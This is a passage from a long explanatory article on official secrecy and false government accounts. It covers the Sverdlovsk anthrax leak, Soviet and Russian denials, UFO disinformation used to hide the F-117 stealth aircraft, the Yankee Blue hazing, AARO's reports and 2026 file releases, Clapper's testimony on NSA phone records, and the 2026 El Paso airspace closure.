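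The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, had estimated in 1986 that as much as 10 kilograms had escaped. William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons programme, said he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figures. The amount mattered because a few milligrams could have come from permitted vaccine research, while kilograms would have implied weapons production. But a large factory can have a small leak, so the size of the release cannot prove what Compound 19 was for. Alibekov said it produced anthrax on an industrial scale, which fits what is now known of the wider Soviet programme.

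### Genetic studies and Russian denials

Scientists later recovered bacterial DNA from the preserved tissue. Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues (2008), in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*, used a small set of genetic markers to place one patient's strain on the anthrax family tree. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, sequenced DNA from two victims' tissue. Only 1.2 per cent of it came from anthrax, but that was enough to cover 99 per cent of a reference genome. The strain resembled natural ones and showed no sign of genetic engineering or selection for antibiotic resistance. Its closest relatives included a Russian vaccine strain.

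Sahl and colleagues think the Soviet programme chose a dangerous natural strain and changed it as little as possible. But the genome alone is also consistent with anthrax from an infected cow, so the case for a laboratory leak still depends on the autopsies, the victims' locations and the wind direction.

Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior officer in the Russian defence ministry's directorate for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, rejected that case in a 1998 newspaper interview. He said the laboratory had held only a few ampoules of anthrax for testing vaccines, that nobody on the base had fallen ill, and that a military release would have killed everyone within two or three days. His claim about the base conflicts with the list of the dead, and his claim about the timing with the results of the monkey experiments.

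He also pointed out that foreign experts had found four strains of anthrax, which he thought ruled out a bomb. An earlier study had found signs of mixed strains in some victims. Sahl and colleagues saw none in the two victims they studied but could not rule out a mixture in the others. But Meselson's team had not claimed that a bomb exploded, and a laboratory that handled several strains could have released more than one.

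Some Russian officials have continued to blame meat, according to The National Interest's *Forget Coronavirus for a Sec*. Wampler and Blanton reported in 2001 that the victims' families had apparently never received the higher pensions that an April 1992 law had promised them.

### The lights over Petrozavodsk

At about 4 a.m. on 20 September 1977, people in Petrozavodsk, in north-western Russia, saw what looked like a huge star. It spread into the shape of a jellyfish and seemed to shower the city with fine rays of light. *Pravda* and other national newspapers printed a TASS correspondent's report. Several northern European governments wrote to the head of the Soviet Academy of Sciences to ask whether a weapons test had caused the light.

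At almost exactly that time, a rocket carrying the satellite Kosmos-955 took off from Plesetsk, to the north-east. Rocket exhaust spreads widely in the thin upper air, where sunlight can reach it while the ground is still dark, much as the U-2 could glow after sunset. James Oberg, an American space writer, identified the launch as the cause, and he is very probably right. Some witnesses elsewhere reported lights an hour or more before the launch, which the rocket cannot explain, though people often get times wrong.

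The Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge the Plesetsk launch site until 1983. A British schoolteacher, Geoffrey Perry, and his pupils had worked out its location in 1966 by studying satellite orbits, so by 1977 it was a secret mainly from Soviet citizens. Officials kept silent about the site, but they actively misled the public about Kosmos-955, a military satellite for intercepting electronic signals, by announcing that it carried scientific equipment for exploring space.

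It is harder to show that anyone lied about the lights. The director of the Pulkovo Observatory, near Leningrad, suggested a meteorite and later an aurora, but he may have been guessing. Scientists working for the Academy considered the launch in a restricted report that autumn but concluded that they could not explain what people had seen. Oberg suspected that their investigation was a ruse, but it seems at least as likely that military secrecy had left them without the information they needed. In 1985 a Soviet magazine published the physicist Yuli Platov's explanation that the rocket launch had caused the lights. He later added that the military had unsuccessfully tested a ballistic missile in the same region at almost the same time.

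### Evidence on public trust

The evidence about trust in Sverdlovsk itself is mostly anecdotal. The high vaccination rate suggests that many people followed official health advice in 1979, but people who doubted the meat story also had good reason to want a vaccine. Romanenko's remark shows that some health workers privately disbelieved what they were telling the public. An American intelligence report of October 1980 mentioned talk in the city of a gas explosion that had killed 100 people, so at least one other story was circulating alongside the official account.

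This evidence is too limited to show how much the outbreak changed people's trust in Soviet or Russian statements about health or the military. Even with good surveys from the early 1990s, it would be hard to separate the outbreak's effect from the effects of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, which the government also tried to conceal at first, and the collapse of the Soviet state.

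## Stealth aircraft and fabricated UFO evidence, from the 1980s to the 2026 file releases

In the 1980s, some American officers reportedly made false evidence of alien spacecraft and gave it to civilians, while others showed similar material to their own colleagues. This went further than the earlier cases, in which officials had to respond to unwanted sightings, such as the rocket launch seen from Petrozavodsk or the U-2 that American pilots saw lit by the evening sun. Much of the evidence for the fabrication comes from The Wall Street Journal's *The Pentagon Disinformation That Fueled America’s UFO Mythology* (2025). Its reporters, Joel Schectman and Aruna Viswanatha, interviewed two dozen officials, scientists and contractors and read thousands of pages of documents and messages. Few of those records are public, and some of the main claims rest on later accounts from people who say they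 took part in the deception.

### Why the F-117's shape was secret

The F-117 was an American attack aircraft that Lockheed designed to be hard to find with radar. A radar set sends out radio pulses and picks up the echoes. An aircraft's radar cross-section measures how strongly it reflects those pulses back to the set. The pulse spreads out on its way to the aircraft and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. The greatest range *R* at which a particular radar can detect an aircraft therefore depends on the cross-section *σ* as follows:

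*R* ∝ *σ*^(1/4)

Modest improvements therefore achieve little. Cutting the cross-section by 90 per cent still leaves the radar with 56 per cent of its range. Cutting it to a ten-thousandth, however, reduces the range to a tenth, so a radar that could detect an ordinary jet at 200 kilometres would detect the new one at 20 kilometres. If the aircraft flew at 900 kilometres an hour, the radar's operators would have 80 seconds of warning instead of 13 minutes.

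Lockheed got much of the reduction in radar reflections from the aircraft's shape. Its engineers built the exterior from flat panels, tilted to reflect radar pulses away from the radar. They chose flat panels mainly because the computers of the 1970s could not calculate reflections from curved surfaces well enough. To calculate how the edges scattered radar waves, they used equations that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published openly in 1962. They also covered the aircraft with materials that absorbed radar waves.

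A photograph would have shown the panels, but not what those materials contained. Soviet engineers could have used it to estimate the angles, build a model and find the directions from which the aircraft was easiest to detect. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, had already announced in August 1980 that the United States could build aircraft that radar had difficulty detecting. The method was still secret, but the aircraft's shape revealed a good part of it.

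The F-117 first flew in June 1981 at Area 51, where the CIA had tested the U-2. The Air Force later based its F-117s at Tonopah, another remote Nevada airfield, and for years flew them only at night. The unit also had older A-7 attack jets, which supported its cover story that it was testing electronics. When an F-117 crashed in California in July 1986 and killed its pilot, the Air Force closed off the area and refused to say what kind of aircraft it was. The Air Force acknowledged the F-117 in November 1988 and released one blurred photograph.

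### The photographs near Area 51

According to The Wall Street Journal, an Air Force colonel visited a bar near Area 51 in the 1980s and gave the owner photographs of what might have been flying saucers. The photographs went up on the walls, and rumours spread locally that the military was testing captured alien technology. In 2023 the colonel, by then retired, told Pentagon investigators that the photographs were doctored and that he had been protecting the stealth programme. Anyone who glimpsed an F-117 might then take it for an alien craft instead of a new weapon.

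The investigators worked for the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), which the Pentagon set up in 2022 on Congress's orders. Its first director was Sean Kirkpatrick, a scientist from a military intelligence centre in Alabama. Congress gave the office unusually wide access to classified programmes so that it could test claims by dozens of former military employees that the US government was secretly studying alien craft.

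The colonel had little to gain from confessing to a deception, and AARO was in a good position to check where he had served. But the Journal did not name him or the bar, and gave no date more exact than the 1980s. It described him as on a mission, but it also reported that investigators did not yet know whether such disinformation came from local commanders or a central programme. His confession is good evidence that an officer planted false photographs, but much weaker evidence that the Air Force had a policy of doing so.

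The trick's usefulness is also doubtful. A saucer story makes a witness easier to dismiss, but it also attracts people with cameras. In 1989 Robert Lazar told a Las Vegas television station that he had worked on alien spacecraft near Area 51, and sightseers soon began gathering on the hills overlooking the base. The government closed two of the best viewpoints in 1995. Lazar's story was far more famous than the colonel's pictures in a bar, so the colonel deserves little of the blame for the crowds, but they were a predictable risk of his method.

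### Paul Bennewitz and Richard Doty

A better-known deception took place at Kirtland Air Force Base in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Paul Bennewitz, whose company beside the base made humidity instruments, began in about 1979 to film lights over a nearby nuclear weapons store and record radio signals, which he believed came from alien craft. He took his evidence to the base in October 1980. Richard Doty, an agent of the Air Force Office of Special Investigations, which handles crime and counter-intelligence, went to see him with a technical adviser.

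Official papers cover only this first stage. The Office of Special Investigations later released reports, written largely by Doty, that describe the visit and a presentation Bennewitz gave to base officials in November. The reports end with Doty telling Bennewitz that the office would not take the matter further, and they contain nothing about deceiving him.

That part of the story first came from William Moore, who co-wrote *The Roswell Incident*. In July 1989 he told a UFO conference in Las Vegas that he had informed on Bennewitz and other researchers for the Office of Special Investigations, hoping to learn real secrets in return. He said he had known that officers were feeding Bennewitz false information about aliens, and that he had once given Bennewitz an altered document. His confession is more credible because it badly damaged his standing among the people who bought his books, and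 because he was describing events he had seen.

Doty has given the fullest account. He has said in interviews, including in the documentary *Mirage Men* (2013), that he deceived Bennewitz on orders. He has also said that the government has evidence of alien visitors. Because he admits to having lied on this subject, his account needs documents to support it, and no written order to mislead Bennewitz has become public. He and Moore agree on the main point, that officers encouraged Bennewitz's beliefs, and this is probably true. The more colourful details in both accounts are best treated as unproven.

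The reason for the deception is even less certain. Greg Bishop, whose book *Project Beta* (2005) relies heavily on both men, argues that Bennewitz had picked up signals from secret work at the base. Kirtland's secret work included research on lasers and on how nuclear explosions affect electronics. If Bennewitz believed the signals came from space, he would not work out what they were, and few people would listen to him. Asking him to stop recording would have revealed that he had found something.

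Bennewitz came to believe that aliens had a base under a mountain near Dulce, New Mexico, and the idea spread widely among UFO enthusiasts. His mental health broke down, and he needed hospital treatment in 1988. He died in 2003. He had believed in the aliens before he met Doty, so nobody can say how much of his illness the deception caused, but Moore said he had watched Bennewitz become more frightened and unstable during it. Leon Davidson had received a true answer about the supposed message from space, but Bennewitz was apparently given false information.

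### Yankee Blue

Bennewitz was a civilian who had come too close to a secret, but the Wall Street Journal also described a deception aimed at the military's own people. For decades, some officers taking command of the Air Force's most secret programmes received a sheet of paper at their first briefing with a photograph of what looked like a flying saucer, described as an "antigravity maneuvering vehicle". They were told that their new programme was part of an effort called Yankee Blue to copy the craft's technology, and that they must never mention it again.

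None of this was true, but many of the officers never found out. One told AARO's investigators he had been warned he could be jailed or executed if he repeated the secret, and he was still visibly terrified. Others had not even told their wives. In 2023 Kirkpatrick's deputy briefed Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, who asked how far the practice had gone. The deputy spoke of "hundreds and hundreds of people" and added, "These men signed NDAs. They thought it was real."

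The rules for special access programmes help to explain how such a crude trick could last. Officers on an access roster could not ask around about what they had heard, or discuss it even with a superior who was not on the same list, which kept the story from the people best able to expose it. An official denial would not have given the trick away either, because the officers would have expected one if the programme were real.

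The Journal called the practice a hazing ritual, but investigators had not settled on a motive and considered both a loyalty test and a more deliberate deception. A false secret could test newcomers, since a leak would do no direct harm and would help identify the leaker. A loyalty test would not explain why nobody told the officers the truth afterwards.

The evidence is stronger for Yankee Blue than for the doctored photographs. Several men described the briefing to investigators, and the Pentagon has publicly acknowledged part of the story. Its spokeswoman, Sue Gough, told the Journal that AARO had found fake classified programme materials about extraterrestrials and had briefed lawmakers and intelligence officials. She did not confirm the name, how many officers had seen the materials, or that anyone had meant them as hazing.

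The Journal's article annoyed many people who take UFO reports seriously. Ryan Graves, who runs the group Americans for Safe Aerospace, objected that it did not account for pilots' frequent sightings, according to Sentinel News' *Backlash against the Wall Street Journal*. He is right that a sheet of paper in a briefing room cannot explain what a pilot sees, but it could help to explain why some sincere former officials believe that the government has a captured spacecraft. Splinter's *Debunking the Wall Street Journal’s UFO Debunking Report* also attacked the article, but accepted that intelligence services have long used UFO stories for their own ends.

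Haines wondered whether the briefings might be the basis of the whole belief in a hidden alien programme, but nobody has shown that they are. Showing it would require tracing particular claims to particular briefings, and AARO has published no such work.

### The missiles in Montana

In 1967 Air Force officer Robert Salas was on duty in an underground bunker in Montana that controlled ten nuclear missiles. He told AARO that at about eight one evening, a guard phoned from above ground to report a glowing reddish-orange oval over the front gate. An alarm then sounded, and all ten missiles were out of action. The next day the Air Force ordered him never to discuss it. Salas was one of five men who told AARO about such events in the 1960s and 1970s.

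The Wall Street Journal reported AARO's explanation. A nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that can damage electronics. The Air Force feared that the pulse from a Soviet strike might disable American missiles, so it built a generator to imitate the pulse without a bomb. The generator stood on a portable platform 60 feet above the site and gathered power until it glowed, sometimes with a blinding orange light. It then discharged in a flash like lightning, and the pulse travelled down cables to the bunker. The crews were told nothing, because if news of the tests had leaked, Moscow would have learned that a first strike might prevent American retaliation.

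This explanation fits the colour of the light and the failure of the missiles, and the reason for secrecy is convincing. But the drawings the Journal printed date from 1973 and 1978, and it cited no record that places the generator in Montana in 1967. The guards would also have had to overlook a large platform outside their gate, or be unaware of a test at the site they were protecting.

Declassified Air Force papers confirm that ten missiles at Echo, another launch centre in the same part of Montana, failed within seconds of each other on 16 March 1967. Engineers later reproduced the fault by feeding a brief electrical pulse into the equipment, which supports some kind of electrical cause. But Strategic Air Command, the headquarters responsible for the missiles, wrote at the time that its inability to explain the failure was cause for "grave concern". It is hard to see why it would have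 written that in a secret message if the Air Force had deliberately caused the failure, though perhaps very few people knew about the test. Until someone publishes a test order or a log, the test explanation is plausible but unproven.

There is no good evidence for a spacecraft either. Salas was underground and did not see the object. He and the other witnesses began speaking publicly only in the 1990s. The Echo unit's official history mentioned rumours of UFOs and dismissed them.

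Salas rejects AARO's explanation and still believes that visitors from space intervened to prevent a nuclear war. He told the Journal, "There is a gigantic coverup, not only by the Air Force." He also complained that the Air Force had never told the crews what was happening. If AARO is right, that complaint is justified. The Air Force would have disabled the weapons Salas was waiting for orders to fire, then kept the reason from him for more than fifty years, leaving him to find his own explanation. Yankee Blue involved forged evidence and this would have involved only silence, but the effect on Salas's trust was much the same.

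### What AARO's 2024 report left out

Congress had ordered AARO to write a full history of the government's dealings with UFOs since 1945. AARO published the first part, *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement*, in March 2024. In a statement reproduced in The Black Vault's *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement*, the Pentagon's press secretary said AARO had reviewed every official investigation, searched classified and open archives, and held dozens of interviews.

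AARO found no evidence that the government or its contractors had ever possessed alien technology. It attributed many sightings to honest mistakes, some of them about secret aircraft such as the F-117. In one story, a former officer had touched an alien craft. He denied it and suggested that someone might have garbled his account of touching an F-117.

Some of the people AARO interviewed had also described a secret compartment called Kona Blue, which they said protected the recovery of "non-human biologics". AARO's *UAP Records* explains that Kona Blue was only a proposal, which its supporters had presented in slides to the Department of Homeland Security. The department never approved or funded it. Another claim was that a piece of magnesium alloy came from a spacecraft that crashed in 1947. Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested it for AARO and found that it was an ordinary alloy made on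 Earth. Both stories could spread without an official lying, because people repeated what others had told them.

The report did not disclose that officers had also fabricated evidence. According to The Wall Street Journal, it omitted the doctored photographs and the Yankee Blue hazing, partly to protect classified secrets and partly to avoid embarrassment. The Air Force pressed hardest for omissions because it thought some details could endanger secret programmes or damage careers. It asked AARO to withhold the hazing even after Kirkpatrick had briefed lawmakers on it. Kirkpatrick retired before AARO finished the report. Gough instead attributed the omissions to an incomplete investigation and said the findings would appear in a second volume later in 2025.

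Both accounts may be true. AARO was still looking into who had started the practice and why, but it could have said so in a sentence. The ban on classifying facts to prevent embarrassment does not require officials to include every unclassified fact in a public report. The Journal called the omission a cover-up, which is a strong word given that AARO had already shared the findings with members of Congress, but a fair description of the effect on the public. AARO was trying to persuade people that they had misunderstood what they saw and heard, while withholding evidence that officers had sometimes deliberately misled them.

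The Pentagon also managed the publication closely. The Black Vault's *FOIA Emails Reveal Pentagon’s Tight Control Over AARO Historical Record Report Rollout* describes 14 pages of internal emails from early 2024, many of them redacted, about the office's public messaging and journalists' access.

### The missing memo

The Journal reported that the defense secretary's office sent a memo across the Air Force in the spring of 2023, ordering the Yankee Blue briefings to stop at once. John Greenewald, who runs The Black Vault, a website that collects government records, requested the memo and related papers under the Freedom of Information Act. The Black Vault's *Pentagon Denies Existence of Yankee Blue Memo Reported by Wall Street Journal* and *Pentagon Reopens Search for Alleged “Yankee Blue” Memo After Initial Denial* (2025) describe the replies.

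| Date | What Greenewald asked for | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Any reports by Air Force investigators on Yankee Blue | No records |
| By September 2025 | Papers from the defense secretary's office for the Haines briefing | No records; he appealed |
| September 2025 | The 2023 memo | No copy in the one correspondence office that staff searched |
| 1 October 2025 | Gough's comment on the memo | She could not confirm any "department-level memo" and suggested asking the Air Force or other services |
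| 12 December 2025 | A wider search for the memo, on appeal | The appeals official sent the request back for a new search |

Greenewald's first headline overstated the September reply, because failing to find a document is not the same as denying that it exists. The December decision requires the Pentagon to search again but, as he acknowledged, does not suggest that the memo is real. The result of the new search does not appear to be public.

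Several explanations could reconcile the Journal's report with the empty searches. The memo might be in a classified system that the correspondence staff do not search, such as one for special access programmes. It might have come from the Air Force, as Gough's careful wording allows, or the Journal's sources might have misremembered an order given in another form. The missing papers for Haines are easier to explain. The deputy who briefed her worked for AARO, so the papers are more likely to be at AARO or in Haines's own office than in the defense secretary's correspondence files.

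The searches therefore weaken the claim about the memo but do little to weaken the claim about the briefings, which Gough had partly confirmed in June. Readers have no official document against which to check either claim.

AARO's second volume should have filled that gap. It did not appear in 2025. On 18 November 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who sits on the armed services and intelligence committees, said she was still waiting for it. Laslo (2026) reported in *AARO public UFO reporting tool "should go live soon"* that she wanted to meet AARO's current director, Jon Kosloski, to ask what was delaying it.

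One possible reason is that AARO is still collecting material. Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon seeks access to vast private UFO records collection* that AARO planned in September to pay for access to a private archive in New Mexico. The archive holds hundreds of thousands of case files, including papers of J. Allen Hynek, the astronomer who advised Project Blue Book, and AARO particularly wanted records from before 1990. The archive could fill gaps in the government's files, but AARO will have to read it carefully because officers reportedly passed false documents to UFO researchers in the 1980s.

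### The file releases since May 2026

The government began publishing UFO files in bulk while the second volume was overdue. President Donald Trump had called for their release in February 2026, and on 8 May the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, opened a website for them under a programme called PURSUE. *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files* (Brown, 2026) lists further releases on 22 May, 12 June, 10 July and 7 August. A sixth batch, released on 18 September, included papers on a little-known military programme that had studied aerospace threats, according to *Pentagon releases more UFO files, including documents on secretive military program* (CBS News, 2026).

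The first batch included records from several agencies, some from the late 1940s. ABC News' *Pentagon releases declassified UFO files from various federal agencies* (2026) found that most of the reports came from military pilots and many sightings were near military operations, probably because the Pentagon has its best sensors there. In one case from 2023, federal law enforcement officers in the western United States separately described glowing orbs, some of which launched others. The Pentagon called this report "among the most compelling" it had. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, praised the release as "unprecedented transparency", although officials had blacked out whole pages of several documents.

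The eighth batch, released on 20 November, contained three videos and 40 documents, according to Richardson's *Pentagon releases eighth batch of declassified UFO files* (2026). One video showed an object near a US Navy vessel in the Middle East. One document was a CIA briefing of 14 August 1952 on the Air Force's investigation of flying saucers. It mentioned some 1,500 reports, 250 of them from that July. In the month of the briefing, Edward Tauss advised the CIA to hide its interest in the subject. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Publishes Eighth Release of Declassified UFO Files on WAR.GOV/UFO* (2026) quoted the Pentagon's chief spokesman as saying that work on the next release had begun.

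Officials chose unresolved cases for the website, meaning ones in which they could not determine what someone had seen. Brown points out that cases often stay unresolved because the data are poor, such as a video with no record of distance or camera settings. AARO's annual report of July 2026 better shows what happens when the data are good. The office received 319 new reports and closed 370 cases, including older ones, and The Black Vault (2026) noted that AARO found an ordinary explanation for every case it closed. AARO had also heard from 262 people who claimed first-hand knowledge of secret government UFO programmes. It judged 255 of the submissions to be outside its remit and selected seven people for further interviews.

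Sceptics found little in the files to surprise them. In *The Newly Released Government UFO Archives Will Leave You Shrugging*, mikersays reports that Joseph Trevithick of the defence news site The War Zone saw "nothing groundbreaking" in the first 162 records. Trevithick thought that a football-shaped object near Japan looked like a Chinese spy balloon. Others complained that some of the material was old. In *Disclosure Pending*, thadvb pointed out that the government had already published the Kona Blue proposal in 2024, and cited the Associated Press as saying that some of the supposedly "never-before-seen" files had been public before.

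People who suspect the government is hiding alien technology welcomed the files but doubted that these were the important ones. The news site Public wrote that there was "still far more secrecy than disclosure" and cited AARO's missing second volume. Representative Anna Paulina Luna has demanded 46 specific videos. The former intelligence officer David Grusch, who told Congress in 2023 that the government had recovered alien craft, has alleged obstruction inside the intelligence agencies. Fliegerfaust asked in the blog post *What if Washington’s new release process is not exposing the evidence chain* why anyone should accept a staged release as transparency when officials had not shown who controlled the remaining records.

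Some of the redactions are probably there because a clear military video can reveal how good the camera was. But the complaint about control is reasonable, because the Pentagon decides what to publish and when. It has mostly published accounts of sightings, which provide little evidence about whether officers forged papers or photographs. After the Yankee Blue forgeries, researchers who found an official-looking paper about a captured spacecraft in a later batch would also have to find out who wrote it and why before they could treat it as evidence of anything else.

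## Official accounts that soon collapsed: phone records in 2013 and the El Paso laser in 2026

Some of the officers briefed on Yankee Blue reportedly believed in it for decades. Two later official accounts failed much faster. In March 2013 James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, told a Senate hearing that the government was not knowingly collecting data on millions of Americans. Twelve weeks later a newspaper published a court order that proved him wrong. In February 2026 Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, blamed drones from a Mexican cartel for the closure of El Paso's airspace, but reporters had a different explanation by that afternoon.

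### What the phone records programme collected

The National Security Agency (NSA) began gathering Americans' phone records in bulk in October 2001, on President George W. Bush's authority alone. From May 2006 it did so under orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. The orders relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Government lawyers argued that everyone's phone records were relevant, because investigators could not know in advance which ones they would need.

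Each day, phone companies sent the NSA records of their customers' calls. Each record included the two phone numbers, the time and length of the call, and technical details such as the identity of the handset. The records did not include names or what was said, although the owners of most numbers are easy to find. The NSA kept the records for five years.

To search them, an analyst started from a single number, known as a seed. One of 22 designated NSA officials had to agree that there was reasonable suspicion linking it to a listed terrorist group. The analyst could then retrieve the records of every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and every number one step further out. If each number had 75 new contacts, the three steps would reach

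75 + 75² + 75³ = 427,575 numbers.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, used this example in its report of January 2014. The NSA used about 300 seeds in 2012, so the board estimated that a year's searches could bring in the records of more than 120 million numbers, though any overlap between searches would lower the figure. The results went into a second database, which analysts could search without having to show grounds for suspicion.

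The NSA did not always keep to these limits. In January 2009 the government admitted to the court that the agency had been checking incoming records daily against a list of nearly 18,000 numbers, only about 2,000 of which had met the test of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this central safeguard had "never functioned effectively". For about six months the NSA needed the court's approval for nearly every search. The public learned of this only in September 2013.

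### Clapper's answer to Senator Wyden

Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and knew about the programme, but secrecy rules stopped him from describing it. He and Senator Mark Udall had hinted since 2011 that the government's interpretation of the Patriot Act would shock people. At a televised hearing on 12 March 2013, Wyden asked Clapper whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and when Wyden pressed him, he added, "Not wittingly."

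Wyden said later that he had sent the question to Clapper's office a day ahead and offered him a chance to amend the answer afterwards. Robert Litt, Clapper's chief lawyer, said that Clapper had not seen the question in advance. Litt also said he had pointed out the mistake after the hearing and told Wyden's staff that Clapper could not correct it publicly because the programme was classified.

On 5 June *The Guardian* published a secret court order requiring a Verizon subsidiary to hand over all its call records daily, including local calls. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked the order. Clapper then explained himself in several ways.

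| Date in 2013 | Clapper's explanation | The difficulty with it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June | He had meant that the NSA does not "voyeuristically" go through Americans' emails | Wyden had asked about any type of data |
| 9 June | He had given the "least untruthful" answer he could in public. To him, collecting data meant taking a book off a library shelf and reading it | The first part suggests he knew that "no" was untrue |
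| 21 June | In a letter to the committee's chair, he called his answer "clearly erroneous". He had been thinking of another programme, which gathered the content of foreigners' communications | He could not have chosen the least untruthful answer about a programme he had not thought of |

The library comparison had some basis, because a Pentagon intelligence manual defined "collected" more narrowly than most people would. But Wyden's phrase was broad, and nobody watching could have known that Clapper was using a special definition.

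Clapper may have misunderstood the question. He was asked about many subjects that day, and he could have avoided answering publicly by offering to reply in a closed session, which officials do often enough that the offer would have revealed little. A person planning to lie would probably also have avoided giving three explanations. But his second explanation, which he gave before the one about confusion, describes a deliberate choice. Whatever he was thinking in March, his office left an answer it knew to be false uncorrected for almost three months.

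Lying to Congress is a crime, unlike issuing a false press release. Some members of Congress asked the Justice Department to investigate Clapper, but it never charged him, and the five-year limit for doing so passed in March 2018. In 2014 he told the Daily Beast that the government should have been open about the programme from the start, and that people would probably have accepted it after the September 2001 attacks.

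Snowden said in 2014 that watching Clapper's testimony had been a breaking point for him. But he had first contacted the journalist Glenn Greenwald in December 2012, before the testimony, so Clapper's false answer did not start the leak. It may have strengthened Snowden's decision to go through with it.

### Why a leak in 2006 had less effect

*USA Today* had reported much of the story seven years earlier, on 11 May 2006, when it wrote that the NSA was building a database of calls with help from three large phone companies. Bush replied that the government was not "trolling through the personal lives" of millions of innocent Americans, but he neither confirmed nor denied that the database existed. Two of the companies denied having given the NSA bulk records under contract, and at the end of June the newspaper said it could not confirm the two companies' part in the programme. Its story was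 largely accurate, but it relied on anonymous sources and the newspaper had no document to support it.

The programme was difficult to expose through ordinary reporting because so few people knew about it. Companies that received court orders for the records could not legally discuss them, and the few members of Congress who objected could only hint. Snowden supplied one of the orders itself, with a judge's signature and the words "all call detail records". Officials could not plausibly dismiss this one document as a misunderstanding, and Clapper acknowledged the programme the next day.

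### What reviewers and courts found

Officials defended the programme by citing its results. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, said that surveillance had helped to disrupt 54 terrorist plots or similar events. At a Senate hearing in October 2013 he agreed that only 13 had any connection to the United States, and that the phone records had been important in one or perhaps two. The figure of 54 included the work of other programmes.

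The oversight board, which had access to classified files on the cases, found no instance involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made "a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". The records had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect in seven years, and he was not planning an attack.

Supporters also argued that searches which found nothing could reassure officials that a foreign plot had no American branch. They cited Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 2001 hijackers, who had telephoned a known safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The board replied that the government was already monitoring the safe house and could have traced the calls without everyone else's records. Searches that find nothing are also less reassuring when records are missing, and *The Washington Post* reported in February 2014 that the NSA was by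 then receiving fewer than 30 per cent of them, partly because the agency had not kept up with the growth of mobile phones.

Three of the board's five members also concluded that section 215 did not authorise the programme. The law let the FBI obtain records, but the companies sent the phone records to the NSA. It also required a link to a particular investigation, which the records did not have when the NSA received them. The other two members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought the government's interpretation was at least reasonable, because more than a dozen judges had approved it under two presidents. But the secret court did not write an opinion explaining why the law allowed the programme until August 2013, after the leak.

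In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the federal appeals court in New York reached the same result as the board's majority. Judge Gerard Lynch called the government's idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted" because it would let the government collect almost any kind of record about everyone. The court did not decide whether the programme was constitutional, and it declined to halt the programme immediately because Congress was already debating a replacement. Before the leak, the ACLU would have struggled to bring the case. As a Verizon customer, it could use the published order to show that the NSA had its records.

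The programme had helped to identify only one suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver. In February 2013 a jury convicted him and three other men of sending or conspiring to send $10,900 to support al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group. The men learned that the phone records had played a part in their prosecution when an FBI official cited the case to Congress as a success that June.

In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the collection had broken the law and might well have been unconstitutional. It upheld the convictions because the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial. Judge Marsha Berzon, who had read the classified file, added that if officials' public statements had suggested otherwise, that impression was "inconsistent with the contents of the classified record". The government's best example of the programme's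 value was therefore weaker than it had told the public.

### The law after 2015

In January 2014 President Barack Obama limited searches to two steps from the starting number, down from three, and asked the court to approve each starting number. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in June 2015, and bulk collection ended that November. The phone companies then kept the records, and the government had to request those connected with a specific number or other identifier. The act also let the secret court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government, and required officials to publish the court's important opinions, at least in summary.

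The narrower system did not work well either. It still brought in more than 500 million records in 2017, counting duplicates. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting every record it had gathered since 2015, because companies had sent it some that it had no right to hold. The NSA had stopped using the system by early 2019. In 2020 the oversight board reported that the system had cost about $100 million and had twice produced information the FBI did not already have. One of those leads came to nothing. The legal authority for the system expired in March 2020, and Congress did not renew it.

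### The closure of El Paso's airspace

The second account concerned something that people could see. On the afternoon of 10 February 2026, airlines called the control tower at El Paso International Airport to ask if the city's skies were still open. Kelly, Hobbs and Mata (2026) report in *The Night the Government Closed the Skies Over El Paso* that the controllers found the question bizarre. At about nine that evening, an alert from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, appeared on their screen. The alert banned flights below 18,000 feet over the city and its surroundings for ten days, starting at 11:30 p.m. It cited "special security reasons" and warned that the government might use deadly force.

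One controller woke Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, at her flat in Washington. Escobar made calls, and an Army official told her that the Army and Customs and Border Protection, the federal border agency, were testing lasers meant to shoot down drones and had ten days left in the trial, which matched the length of the closure.

Local officials had much less information. NOTUS's *‘Mass Confusion’* draws on nearly 100 of their messages, which the news site obtained under Texas and New Mexico public records laws. The FAA's own traffic manager in El Paso knew only what was in the notice. "I've called everyone. No one knows nothing," one official wrote. The airport brought in extra police to deal with angry passengers.

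The FAA lifted the closure at seven the next morning. Airlines had cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures, and some medical flights had to change course, according to Kim, Finley and colleagues (2026), in *Pentagon-FAA dispute over lasers to thwart cartel drones led to airspace closure*. Duffy, whose department includes the FAA, then posted that the FAA and the Pentagon had "acted swiftly to address a cartel drone incursion" and that "the threat has been neutralized". The Pentagon issued a similar statement.

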